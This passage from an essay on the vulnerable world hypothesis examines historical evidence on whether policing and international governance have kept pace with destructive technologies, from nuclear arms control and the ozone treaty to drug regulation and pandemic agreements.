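Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or even 2,000 years ago. Weapons experts told him that one person could kill several hundred people at most. A person could do that long ago with fire or poison, or by sinking a ship. In The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, he extends the argument to groups. The September 11 hijackers killed at most about 150 people each. The atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, but the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, so he puts the ratio at around one death for each person involved.

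In 2018, Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, looked for a trend in how much damage small actors can do. He used an index that the military historian Trevor Dupuy devised to estimate how many people a weapon could kill under ideal conditions. The deadliness of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg said he found no "strong trend in small actor damage". Robin Hanson quotes Sandberg and Dupuy in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* to support his own doubts.

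The historical cases all fall within Kelly's limit of a few hundred deaths. Keith's bomb killed about 80 people in 1875; Timothy McVeigh, who had some help, killed 168 in Oklahoma City in 1995; and the Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 in 2015. These cases are too few and too varied to establish a trend.

His ratio for nuclear weapons is less convincing, because it doesn't separate making a weapon from using one. Building the first atomic bombs took a vast organization, but a crew of 12 flew the plane that bombed Hiroshima. One reader of Hanson's post made a similar point about Sandberg's cost figures, noting that someone who steals a nuclear weapon doesn't have to pay to build it. The difference matters even more for a pathogen, which could reproduce after its release, or for a method that anybody could copy once a skilled team had published it.

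Kelly's explanation for the pattern is more useful than the ratio. He thinks powerful weapons require many people, and that the more people a project needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to help or try to stop it. If so, police have had an advantage, because large plots produce informers and suspicious purchases. Bostrom's easy bomb would remove that advantage because it would need few people, but Kelly doubts anyone will ever build one. He concedes that superhuman AI might one day replace an attacker's helpers, but argues that society could use the same AI to find and stop the attacker.

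The claim also covers only killing. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) describes a man in California who tricked women and teenage girls into downloading malware, spied on them and blackmailed them. The FBI caught him, but he might have escaped punishment in a country with weaker policing. One person can harm more strangers at a distance than before, though this falls far short of devastating civilization.

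### A test that has not happened

If Kelly and Sandberg are right, policing has never faced a Type-1 vulnerability like Bostrom's easy bomb. Dynamite and airliners were never destructive enough to count as one, and biological weapons have so far been too difficult for the people who wanted them. The trend is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, which is about a future technology that would break the trend.

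Police and regulators adapted, sometimes impressively, but they never came close to stopping everyone, which limits what critics of the hypothesis can take from the record. Preventing 80 to 85 percent of hijackings was a major success when each one endangered a planeload of people, but that rate would be far too low against weapons that could each kill a billion. Even if police stopped 99 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be about 63 percent.

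The failures don't give Bostrom's hypothesis much support either. Governments tolerated some hijackings and left DNA suppliers to police themselves partly because tighter controls seemed too expensive for the harm they would prevent. They might spend far more, and accept far more intrusion, if a single attack could kill a billion people. But the response lags of 8, 12 and 24 years are reason to doubt that they could set up such controls before the first attack.

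## Did international governance adapt when states gained more destructive means?

When the British Parliament wanted to stop the Fenian bombers, it could pass a law and send the police to enforce it. Nobody has such authority over states, so they have to deal with new weapons mostly by agreeing with each other. How well they do this tests the second feature of the default condition, limited capacity for global governance. The longest record is on nuclear weapons, but states have also had to deal with damage to the ozone layer, biological weapons and climate change.

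### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, before the atomic bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that an arms race would follow the war unless states put atomic energy under international control. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the warning achieved little. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

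International control of atomic energy became American policy within months of Hiroshima. In March 1946 a group of State Department advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would not work, because a state could cheat too easily. They wanted a United Nations authority to own all uranium mining and refining and to run every dangerous facility. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

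President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His revised plan would have abolished the Security Council veto on atomic matters, punished violators swiftly, and begun with a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each state would punish its own violators. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

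Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was the order of the steps. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Another was that openness conflicted with security, since inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Several American generals did favor attacking the Soviet program before it could produce a weapon.

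Neither the American nor the Soviet government much wanted an agreement. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union worked in secret, and its test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers, who had greatly overestimated how long it would take to build a bomb.

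Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think its success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, or a Soviet Union content with junior status. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

The episode supports part of the objection that the hypothesis wrongly holds governance fixed. The weapon frightened governments into considering arrangements that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier, but it was also so valuable that neither side would risk going without it.

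### Arms control and its decline

The talks continued until the Soviet test, according to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. By then the arms race that Bohr had predicted was well under way. The superpowers had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Bostrom puts the Cold War peak at 70,000 warheads.

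In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, while urgent messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. The two countries set up a direct communications line the next year, and most of the important arms control agreements followed over the next half-century.

| Year | Agreement | What it did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
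| 1963 | Hotline | Let the American and Soviet governments communicate directly in a crisis | Still in place |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests except underground | In force; China and France never joined |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Let five states keep nuclear weapons while other members gave them up and accepted inspections | In force, with four nuclear-armed states outside it |
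| 1972 | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Froze numbers of missile launchers and limited missile defenses | The US left the missile defense treaty in 2002 |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of medium range | Ended in 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | Made deep cuts in long-range weapons | Expired in 2009 |
| 2010 | New START | Limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

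It took 18 years after Hiroshima to reach the first two agreements. Reductions came later still, but they have cut the world's stockpile to roughly 12,000 warheads, less than a fifth of the peak.

Much of the system that produced those cuts is now gone. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in 2026 without a successor, three years after Russia suspended its participation. China, which never accepted such limits, has been expanding its arsenal quickly. Governance can therefore catch up with a weapon and fall behind again, because the knowledge of how to build it can outlast the agreements to control it. Controlling a danger that lasts for centuries requires institutions that can last as long.

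### Success, deterrence or luck?

One argument that states adapted successfully is that few of them have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but today nine do. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Another argument is that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

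The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some credit for the small number of nuclear states. It gave countries a way to show their neighbors that they were not building a bomb. But bombs are also hard to make, and many countries that could have built them were under an ally's protection. The treaty has not always been enough by itself. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a member of the treaty.

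The absence of nuclear war is harder to credit to treaties. Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz thought the probability of war between the superpowers was "practically nil" because of their military plans and their fear of escalation. Waltz also expected the spread of nuclear weapons to produce the same stability elsewhere. If he was right, governance achieved little by stopping proliferation, because new nuclear states would also have been deterred from war.

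Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), quotes Art and Waltz to disagree with them. He thinks there would have been no third world war even without nuclear weapons. On his account, Soviet leaders had suffered terribly in two world wars, did not want another, and hoped to gain ground through revolution and subversion instead. He returned to the argument in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), pointing out that decades of fears about an imminent apocalypse have not come true.

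Mueller doesn't credit institutions either. He considers most efforts to control nuclear weapons irrelevant, though he praises the American program that helped secure former Soviet ones. *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, a reader's notes on one of his books, suggests that he only slightly underrates such efforts. The two best-known optimists about nuclear war therefore offer little support for the static-baseline objection. Waltz attributes the peace to fear and Mueller to what leaders wanted, and neither thinks that global governance kept pace with nuclear weapons.

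Pessimists attribute the absence of nuclear war largely to luck. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) estimated how much luck was involved by considering three ways a nuclear war could have started between 1945 and 2011.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at between a third and a half, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 percent. Lundgren gave their views equal weight, which yields about 21 percent. He then lowered this estimate because that crisis and others passed without a major attack, and ended with a 14 percent risk from all Cold War crises together.

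The second was a false alarm. Lundgren weighted known and estimated mishaps by how easily someone could have mistaken them for an attack. False missile warnings counted five times as much as ordinary mishaps in a crisis, because leaders would have had 15 minutes or less to decide. In 1979, for example, a simulation of a huge Soviet attack appeared on American warning screens, and in 1995 Russian officers took a Norwegian research rocket for a submarine-launched missile. He put the overall risk from mishaps during the Cold War at 35 percent.

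That figure depends heavily on one incident. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the bunker that received the warning, had no hard evidence that it was false, but told his superiors that it was. Sunlight had set off the sensors. Lundgren counts this as the one time a system mistook a mishap for an attack, because Petrov's procedures called for him to report the warning as real. Without the incident, Lundgren's estimate falls from 35 percent to 15. One could also count Petrov as a safeguard that worked, since he was there to use his judgment and used it well, though an unreliable one, since he had to ignore his instructions to do so.

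Crises and mishaps together carried a 44 percent risk of nuclear war. Lundgren raises the figure to 61 percent by adding the third route, a conventional war that turned nuclear, and by allowing for events that could easily have happened but did not. For instance, the superpowers had no crisis like Cuba after they began preparing to launch missiles on warning of an attack. He estimates that such a crisis would then have carried a 37 percent risk, compared with 14 percent in 1962.

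Many of these inputs are unavoidably guesses. Changing every main assumption in the optimistic direction lowers the estimate from 61 percent to 16 percent, and changing them all in the pessimistic direction raises it to 95 percent. It would be strange to call even a 16 percent risk, about that of one round of Russian roulette, a success for governance.

Other estimates are lower. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* gives a current risk of around 0.38 percent a year, which would add up to 15 percent over a period as long as the Cold War. Small differences in annual risk matter over long periods. Hellman calculates that at 1 percent a year, a child born today would have a less than even chance of living 85 years without a nuclear war.

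The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't establish which rate is right. The chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 44 percent if the annual risk had been 1 percent, and about 92 percent if it had been 0.1 percent. This evidence favors the lower rate by only about two to one, so someone who began with strong reasons to believe the higher rate should still believe it.

A nuclear war might not have devastated civilization in Bostrom's sense. Lundgren's lower figure of 300 million deaths is about 8 percent of the world's population in the years he considers, roughly half of Bostrom's threshold. His figure of 3 billion, for a war followed by nuclear winter, is far above it. The Cold War was therefore less likely to end in such devastation than in nuclear war, perhaps much less likely.

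Lundgren also shows that Waltz could be right that deterrence works and still wrong to be content with it. He estimates that nuclear threats prevented about two-thirds of the general wars that would otherwise have happened, and that the world avoided about two such wars for each nuclear war it risked. He thinks the risk outweighed this benefit, because one nuclear war could easily be more than five times as destructive as a conventional world war, and more than fifty times if it caused a nuclear winter.

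### Why the ozone layer was easier

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upward and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol.

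The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, and rich countries had almost entirely stopped making the chemicals by 1996. Governments took 13 years from the first warning to agree on a treaty and 22 to end most production in those countries, but the damage developed even more slowly. The Antarctic hole will probably not close until the 2060s.

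Several things made agreement easier than it was for nuclear weapons:

- **Few producers.** A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter.
- **Substitutes.** Companies could develop other chemicals for most uses, and the big producers stood to profit from selling them.
- **Slow harm.** CFCs did their damage over decades, so governments could start with a weak treaty and strengthen it as they learned more.
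- **Aligned incentives.** For a rich country such as the United States, preventing skin cancers was worth more than the cost of giving up CFCs. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch.

No state's survival depended on CFCs, so cheating offered little advantage. It was also fairly easy to detect. When emissions of one banned CFC began rising again after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air, and emissions then fell. Scientists could do this without entering a factory, whereas in 1946 the United States could not have checked on Soviet physicists without access to Soviet territory.

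### Biological weapons and climate change

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons, but it had no inspectors. The United States had given up its program in 1969, partly because its military doubted the weapons were very useful. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its program, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992.

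The Soviet biological weapons program was one of the worst failures in the record, because the Biological Weapons Convention may have made other countries feel safer while the danger grew. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) describes the program as the largest of its kind ever, and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Inspection is difficult because laboratories can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. The convention did help make biological weapons disreputable, and few states are thought to want them, but this offers little protection from a state that does.

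Climate policy lacks most of the advantages that governments had with CFCs. Almost everyone burns fossil fuels, substitutes were expensive until recently, and each country is tempted to free-ride on the others. The harm is slow, as it was with ozone, which has given governments time to learn but has also made it easier to delay. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are still about two-thirds higher than in 1990. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time.

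Government subsidies have helped make solar power cheap, and expected warming this century has fallen over the past decade to a little under 3 degrees on current policies. That would still be very harmful, but it is far less than the 15 or 20 degrees in Bostrom's example. But if the climate had been as sensitive as he imagines, three decades of mostly rising emissions would have been disastrous.

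### Why great powers put themselves first

The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain this uneven record. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, describe his earlier work as one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk. His dissertation uses "securitization" to mean persuading people that something threatens their survival, so that they accept extraordinary measures against it, such as COVID lockdowns. "Macrosecuritization" is securitization on a larger scale, and Sears focuses on cases where the survival of all humanity is at stake.

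*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies his work to AI, lists his ten cases. Four were at least partly successful: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. The other six were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and artificial intelligence. Because four of the ten concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, the cases are not independent and do not establish a 40 percent success rate.

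Sears studied three cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. In his abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he identifies agreement or rivalry among the great powers as the main cause of success or failure. In each case, one account of the danger is that humanity must protect itself from a technology, and another is that the nation must protect itself from a rival who might get it first. When the second account prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the technology. Sears thinks three conditions affect which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, what influential groups at home want, and what leaders believe about the threat.

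The theory fits the Baruch Plan very well, but part of it is close to true by definition, because states can hardly take extraordinary joint action without the great powers' agreement. The three conditions explain more, but a few cases are not enough to show how much each matters.

Belfield also questions some of the classifications, asking whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union violated it on such a large scale. He suggests the limits on missile defenses as a better example of cooperation between great powers. Those limits lasted 30 years, until one of the two powers no longer wanted them. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are stricter than Sears and find that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed. They compare the atomic talks of the 1940s with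 the climate talks of 1987 to 1992 and argue that policymakers "eternalize" such threats, coming to see them as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work and examines why nuclear weapons still exist. A summary by its author, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity, and by the time they agreed, governments had built their defenses around it. The yearly risk may also be low enough that each generation accepts it in exchange for the benefits of deterrence, even if the weapons will almost certainly be used eventually. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war would probably kill them, yet few called it one of their country's biggest problems.

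If this is right, the static-baseline objection overstates how strongly danger motivates people. Even an enormous danger can create little pressure for change if it seems unlikely this year and nobody knows what to do about it.

### A targeted fix or a new condition?

None of these cases took the world out of the default condition. That would have required a mechanism that worked reliably even when states' vital security was at stake. The Montreal Protocol did not involve vital security. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but any member can withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003 before testing a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons.

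The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have come closest to global governance. It would have created an international authority with its own mines and reactors, a very large step in one field, even though states would have kept their armies and other weapons. Governments seriously considered the plan for less than a year.

States have achieved targeted fixes. The two that worked best each controlled a bottleneck that outsiders could monitor, and neither required much of the great powers. For nuclear weapons the bottleneck is fissile material, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognized nuclear states keep their arsenals. If ordinary uranium had been enough for a bomb, inspectors would have had to guard every uranium mine in the world. Critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis can reasonably argue that targeted fixes might be enough for future dangers with such a bottleneck. The record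 supports that argument much less for dangers without one, or for weapons that the great powers want for themselves.

Sears suggested a bleaker possibility, which he called the "anarchy-technology dilemma". Civilizations may usually become able to destroy themselves before they develop the political structures to prevent it, which might explain why nobody has found intelligent life elsewhere. This is speculation, but it doesn't assume that governance stays fixed, because governance could improve steadily and still develop too slowly.

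### Only survivors can look back

Judging institutions by this record also risks survivorship bias. Suppose half of all civilizations destroyed themselves within 80 years of inventing nuclear weapons. People in the other half would look back on 80 years without a catastrophe, and some would conclude that their institutions had coped well. Philosophers disagree about how far people can treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low.

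The bias is weaker for disasters that fall short of extinction. If a nuclear war had killed 15 percent of humanity in 1983, billions of people would have survived to record it, so the absence of such a record is real evidence. Near misses also provide evidence, because people survive them, but the record of them is incomplete. Lundgren relied on a list of 20 mishaps, mostly on the American side, and had to assume that about as many had occurred on the more secretive Soviet side.

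The historical record also includes only dangers that civilization survived. The bombs dropped on Japan destroyed two cities, the anthrax leak killed dozens of people, and CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which can recover. In each case, the damage was limited enough that governments could fail at first and try again.

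## Does governance adapt only after a disaster?

Parliament passed its explosives law after bombs went off in London, and the American government ordered airport screening after years of hijackings. Political scientists can explain fairly well why governments so often wait until someone gets hurt. If they always wait, the static-baseline objection faces a serious problem, because a civilization can't adapt after a disaster that destroys it.

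Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals a risk of worse harm. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Officials can attend to only a few problems at once, and a focusing event moves a problem up their list. It also helps people who already wanted change, because defenders of the existing rules now have to explain the damage. Congress argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, then passed a law in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. But Birkland found that some disasters have much less effect than others. Earthquakes led to more pressure for preventive policy than hurricanes did, partly because geologists and engineers were organized and had proposals ready.

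In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used "punctuated equilibrium," a term from evolutionary biology, to describe how policy changes little for years and can then change quickly. In their account, a small circle of officials, legislators and firms makes the decisions in most areas of policy, and others leave it alone as long as the public thinks well of the results. The arrangement can collapse quickly if critics persuade people to see the subject differently, or take their case to a court or another committee.

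Governance of American nuclear power, one of their main examples, did not need a disaster to adapt. Critics had been winning over the public, the courts and state regulators since the late 1960s. By the time a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, orders for new plants had almost stopped.

Disasters are neither necessary nor sufficient for governance to change. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) suggests that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant new regulation. It also notes that Congress created a program against acid rain in 1990 without a crisis to prompt it.

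### Thirty-six years of exploding boilers

Early American steamboats used high-pressure boilers, which were light and powerful but prone to bursting. The *Washington*'s boiler exploded on the Ohio River in 1816 and killed several people. By 1848, according to the federal Commissioner of Patents, 233 explosions had killed about 2,560 people.

Many legislators doubted that the Constitution let them regulate private boats, and thought owners already had enough reason to protect their own property. People also disagreed about why boilers burst, and one popular theory was that overheated water turned into explosive gas. In 1830 the Treasury began paying the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to run experiments. In its 1836 report, the Institute rejected the gas theory, attributed explosions to causes such as excessive pressure, low water, bad materials and careless operators,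 and proposed a detailed law.

Congress passed a much weaker law in July 1838, after explosions on the steamboats *Moselle* and *Pulaski* had killed more than 200 people that spring and summer. The act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, but it did not say what made a boiler safe or require inspectors to know much about boilers. Explosions killed about 277 people in 1850 and 407 in 1851.

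The act of August 1852 finally did most of what the experts wanted. It limited boiler pressure, required tests at pressures higher than boilers would face in use, and made engineers and pilots get licenses. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system. Deaths from explosions fell markedly, although the *Sultana*, a badly overloaded passenger boat, blew up on the Mississippi in 1865 and killed more than a thousand people.

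Effective regulation came 36 years after the *Washington* exploded, and more than 3,000 people died in the meantime. Congress had a sound explanation of the explosions for the last 16 of those years. The country could survive this delay because each explosion destroyed only one boat.

### The elixir and the drug law

A century later, Congress took only eight months to pass a drug law after a mass poisoning. In the fall of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and checked the mixture only for appearance, flavor and fragrance. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) gives the usual death toll of 105, and The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 34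 of the dead were children.

The law did not require companies to test new drugs for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the drug only because it was mislabeled. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not. According to the FDA's own history, the agency sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to look for the drug and recovered almost all of the 240 gallons the company had distributed.

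Major medical journals had warned of the possible dangers of sulfanilamide, and the FDA surveyed its manufacturers in the summer of 1937. According to *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, officials drafted an outline for regulating the drug but did not put it into effect in time.

A drug bill had also been before Congress since June 1933. David Cavers, who helped draft it, says in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The Senate had approved versions in 1935 and in March 1937. The fight was over how strong the law would be. Apple growers wanted courts to have more power to overturn limits on pesticide residues, and drug makers wanted to keep the FDA from regulating their advertising. Newspapers, which sold that advertising, mostly ignored the bill.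 Cavers found only one front-page mention in the *New York Times*, about a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

Cavers calls the deaths "directly responsible" for the requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. The earlier bills had no such provision, and he thinks the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if one had passed. Without the poisonings, Congress would probably have passed a drug law around the same time, but without the safety requirement, its most important safeguard.

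Carpenter and Sin (2007) examined the sulfanilamide case in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* because scholars often say that tragedies cause regulation, yet hardly anyone, they complained, had tested the claim. In a later interview for WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Daniel Carpenter said that the sulfanilamide deaths did most to bring about the requirement that drugs be approved before sale. But he thinks that reform takes more than a crisis and also needs an agency that the public, scientists and Congress trust reasonably well. The FDA had that trust, and it had spent years collecting examples of harmful products for an exhibit that a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors." The official report on the poisonings then presented them as avoidable, and MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* describes this as the basis for redrafting the stalled bill.

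Congress had been working on the bill for more than four years before anyone took the elixir, so eight months is a misleading measure of how quickly it could deal with a new danger. An equally deadly accident in a field with no agency, experts or bill might not have led Congress to act.

The 1938 law also helped with a danger its drafters had not foreseen. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she thought the evidence for its safety was poor. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by strengthening the FDA again, but the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* argues that the main changes concerned whether drugs worked, not whether they were safe. The Cato Institute generally opposes such regulation, but it is largely right here. Reformers often use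 a disaster to pass measures they already wanted, whether or not those measures would have prevented it.

### COVID-19 as a global test

COVID-19 was a focusing event for every government at once. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that nearly 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and on May 20, 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against, and 11 abstained.

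The main bargain is between countries that may find a dangerous pathogen and countries whose companies can make vaccines. Members would share samples and genetic sequences quickly. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic, at least half of that share free. The agreement also sets up a supply network, provides for a body to coordinate funding, and commits members to plans for preventing outbreaks.

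Governments left out most of what would have made these promises binding in a crisis. The WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations, and it cannot inspect an outbreak without the host country's consent. The agreement sets no penalties or fixed contributions. Companies share their technology only on terms they have accepted. Governments also left the detailed rules for the main bargain to an annex, which they were supposed to settle by May 2026. No country can sign the agreement until the assembly adopts that annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it.

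In late 2026, nearly seven years after the virus appeared, the agreement is still not in force. The United States, which has many of the most important drug companies, left the talks in January 2025 and the WHO a year later. Governments did agree on a smaller reform in 2024, when they amended the existing International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency." The change has applied to most members since September 2025.

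A defender of the static-baseline objection could reply that COVID-19 was too mild. Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths is about 80 times the WHO's estimate for COVID-19, and a pandemic near that size would frighten governments far more. But it would also kill many of the officials, doctors and factory workers who would have to respond. Greater fear would also not necessarily settle the main obstacle, which was a dispute over who would share what with whom. During the COVID-19 pandemic, frightened governments bought up vaccines for their own citizens first.

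### When the first disaster comes too late

Governments could learn from steamboat explosions and poisoned medicine because most of the country survived them, people could see the harm, and investigators could find the cause. New dangers may lack one or more of these features.

Some of Bostrom's own assumptions make a survivable first disaster fairly likely. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, the death toll from a single attack could be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone alive, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Only the last of these exceeds his threshold for devastation, though a billion comes close. In the first three of the five cases, more than 98 percent of humanity would still be alive to respond.

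But there may be more than one attack. Twelve attacks that each killed a hundred million people would reach the threshold, and if the method was easy to copy, they could come within weeks. Bostrom points out that after one such attack, everyone would know that it was possible. Potential attackers would learn what to do from the same disaster that led governments to act.

Bostrom thinks that after "several spectacular warning shots," the public might accept universal surveillance and even a policy that jailed a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He warns that the will to act "may never materialize" for dangers without such warning shots. These could include the climate damage he imagines arriving late and all at once.

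Harm can also stay hidden after it has begun. Doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide because it caused rare and obvious deformities. Carpenter says nobody knows how many pregnancies the drug ended, and that the number may be in the thousands or tens of thousands. If it had caused only miscarriages, which are common anyway, doctors might have taken much longer to suspect it.

Even a highly visible disaster may not reveal its cause. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus behind COVID-19 spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory. In 2025 a group of WHO advisers said that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but that they could not rule out a laboratory leak without information China had not provided. An animal origin would be a reason to change wildlife markets and farms, while a leak would be a reason to tighten laboratory safety. Governments could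 sensibly do both, but each industry can use the uncertainty to blame the other.

### Near misses, calculations and Asilomar

People can learn about a danger from near misses, experiments and forecasts before it causes a catastrophe.

Aviation has a good system for learning from near misses, but it emerged only after a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but had no regular way to warn other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system that let any crew report mistakes.

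People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people often treated one as a success and became more willing to take the same risk again. Secrecy makes near misses even harder to learn from, as it did with many of the nuclear false alarms.

For some dangers, calculation is the only safe way to learn. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first atomic test confirmed this in 1945. A 1946 report on the danger to the atmosphere still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Bostrom compares the correct calculation with the mistaken one for the Castle Bravo test in 1954,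 and thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the second and not the first.

The best-known case of scientists acting before anyone was hurt comes from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert genes from a virus that causes tumors in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to stop certain kinds of gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks better.

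About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those with higher estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They would postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, then relaxed them over the next several years as experiments suggested that the risks were lower than people had feared.

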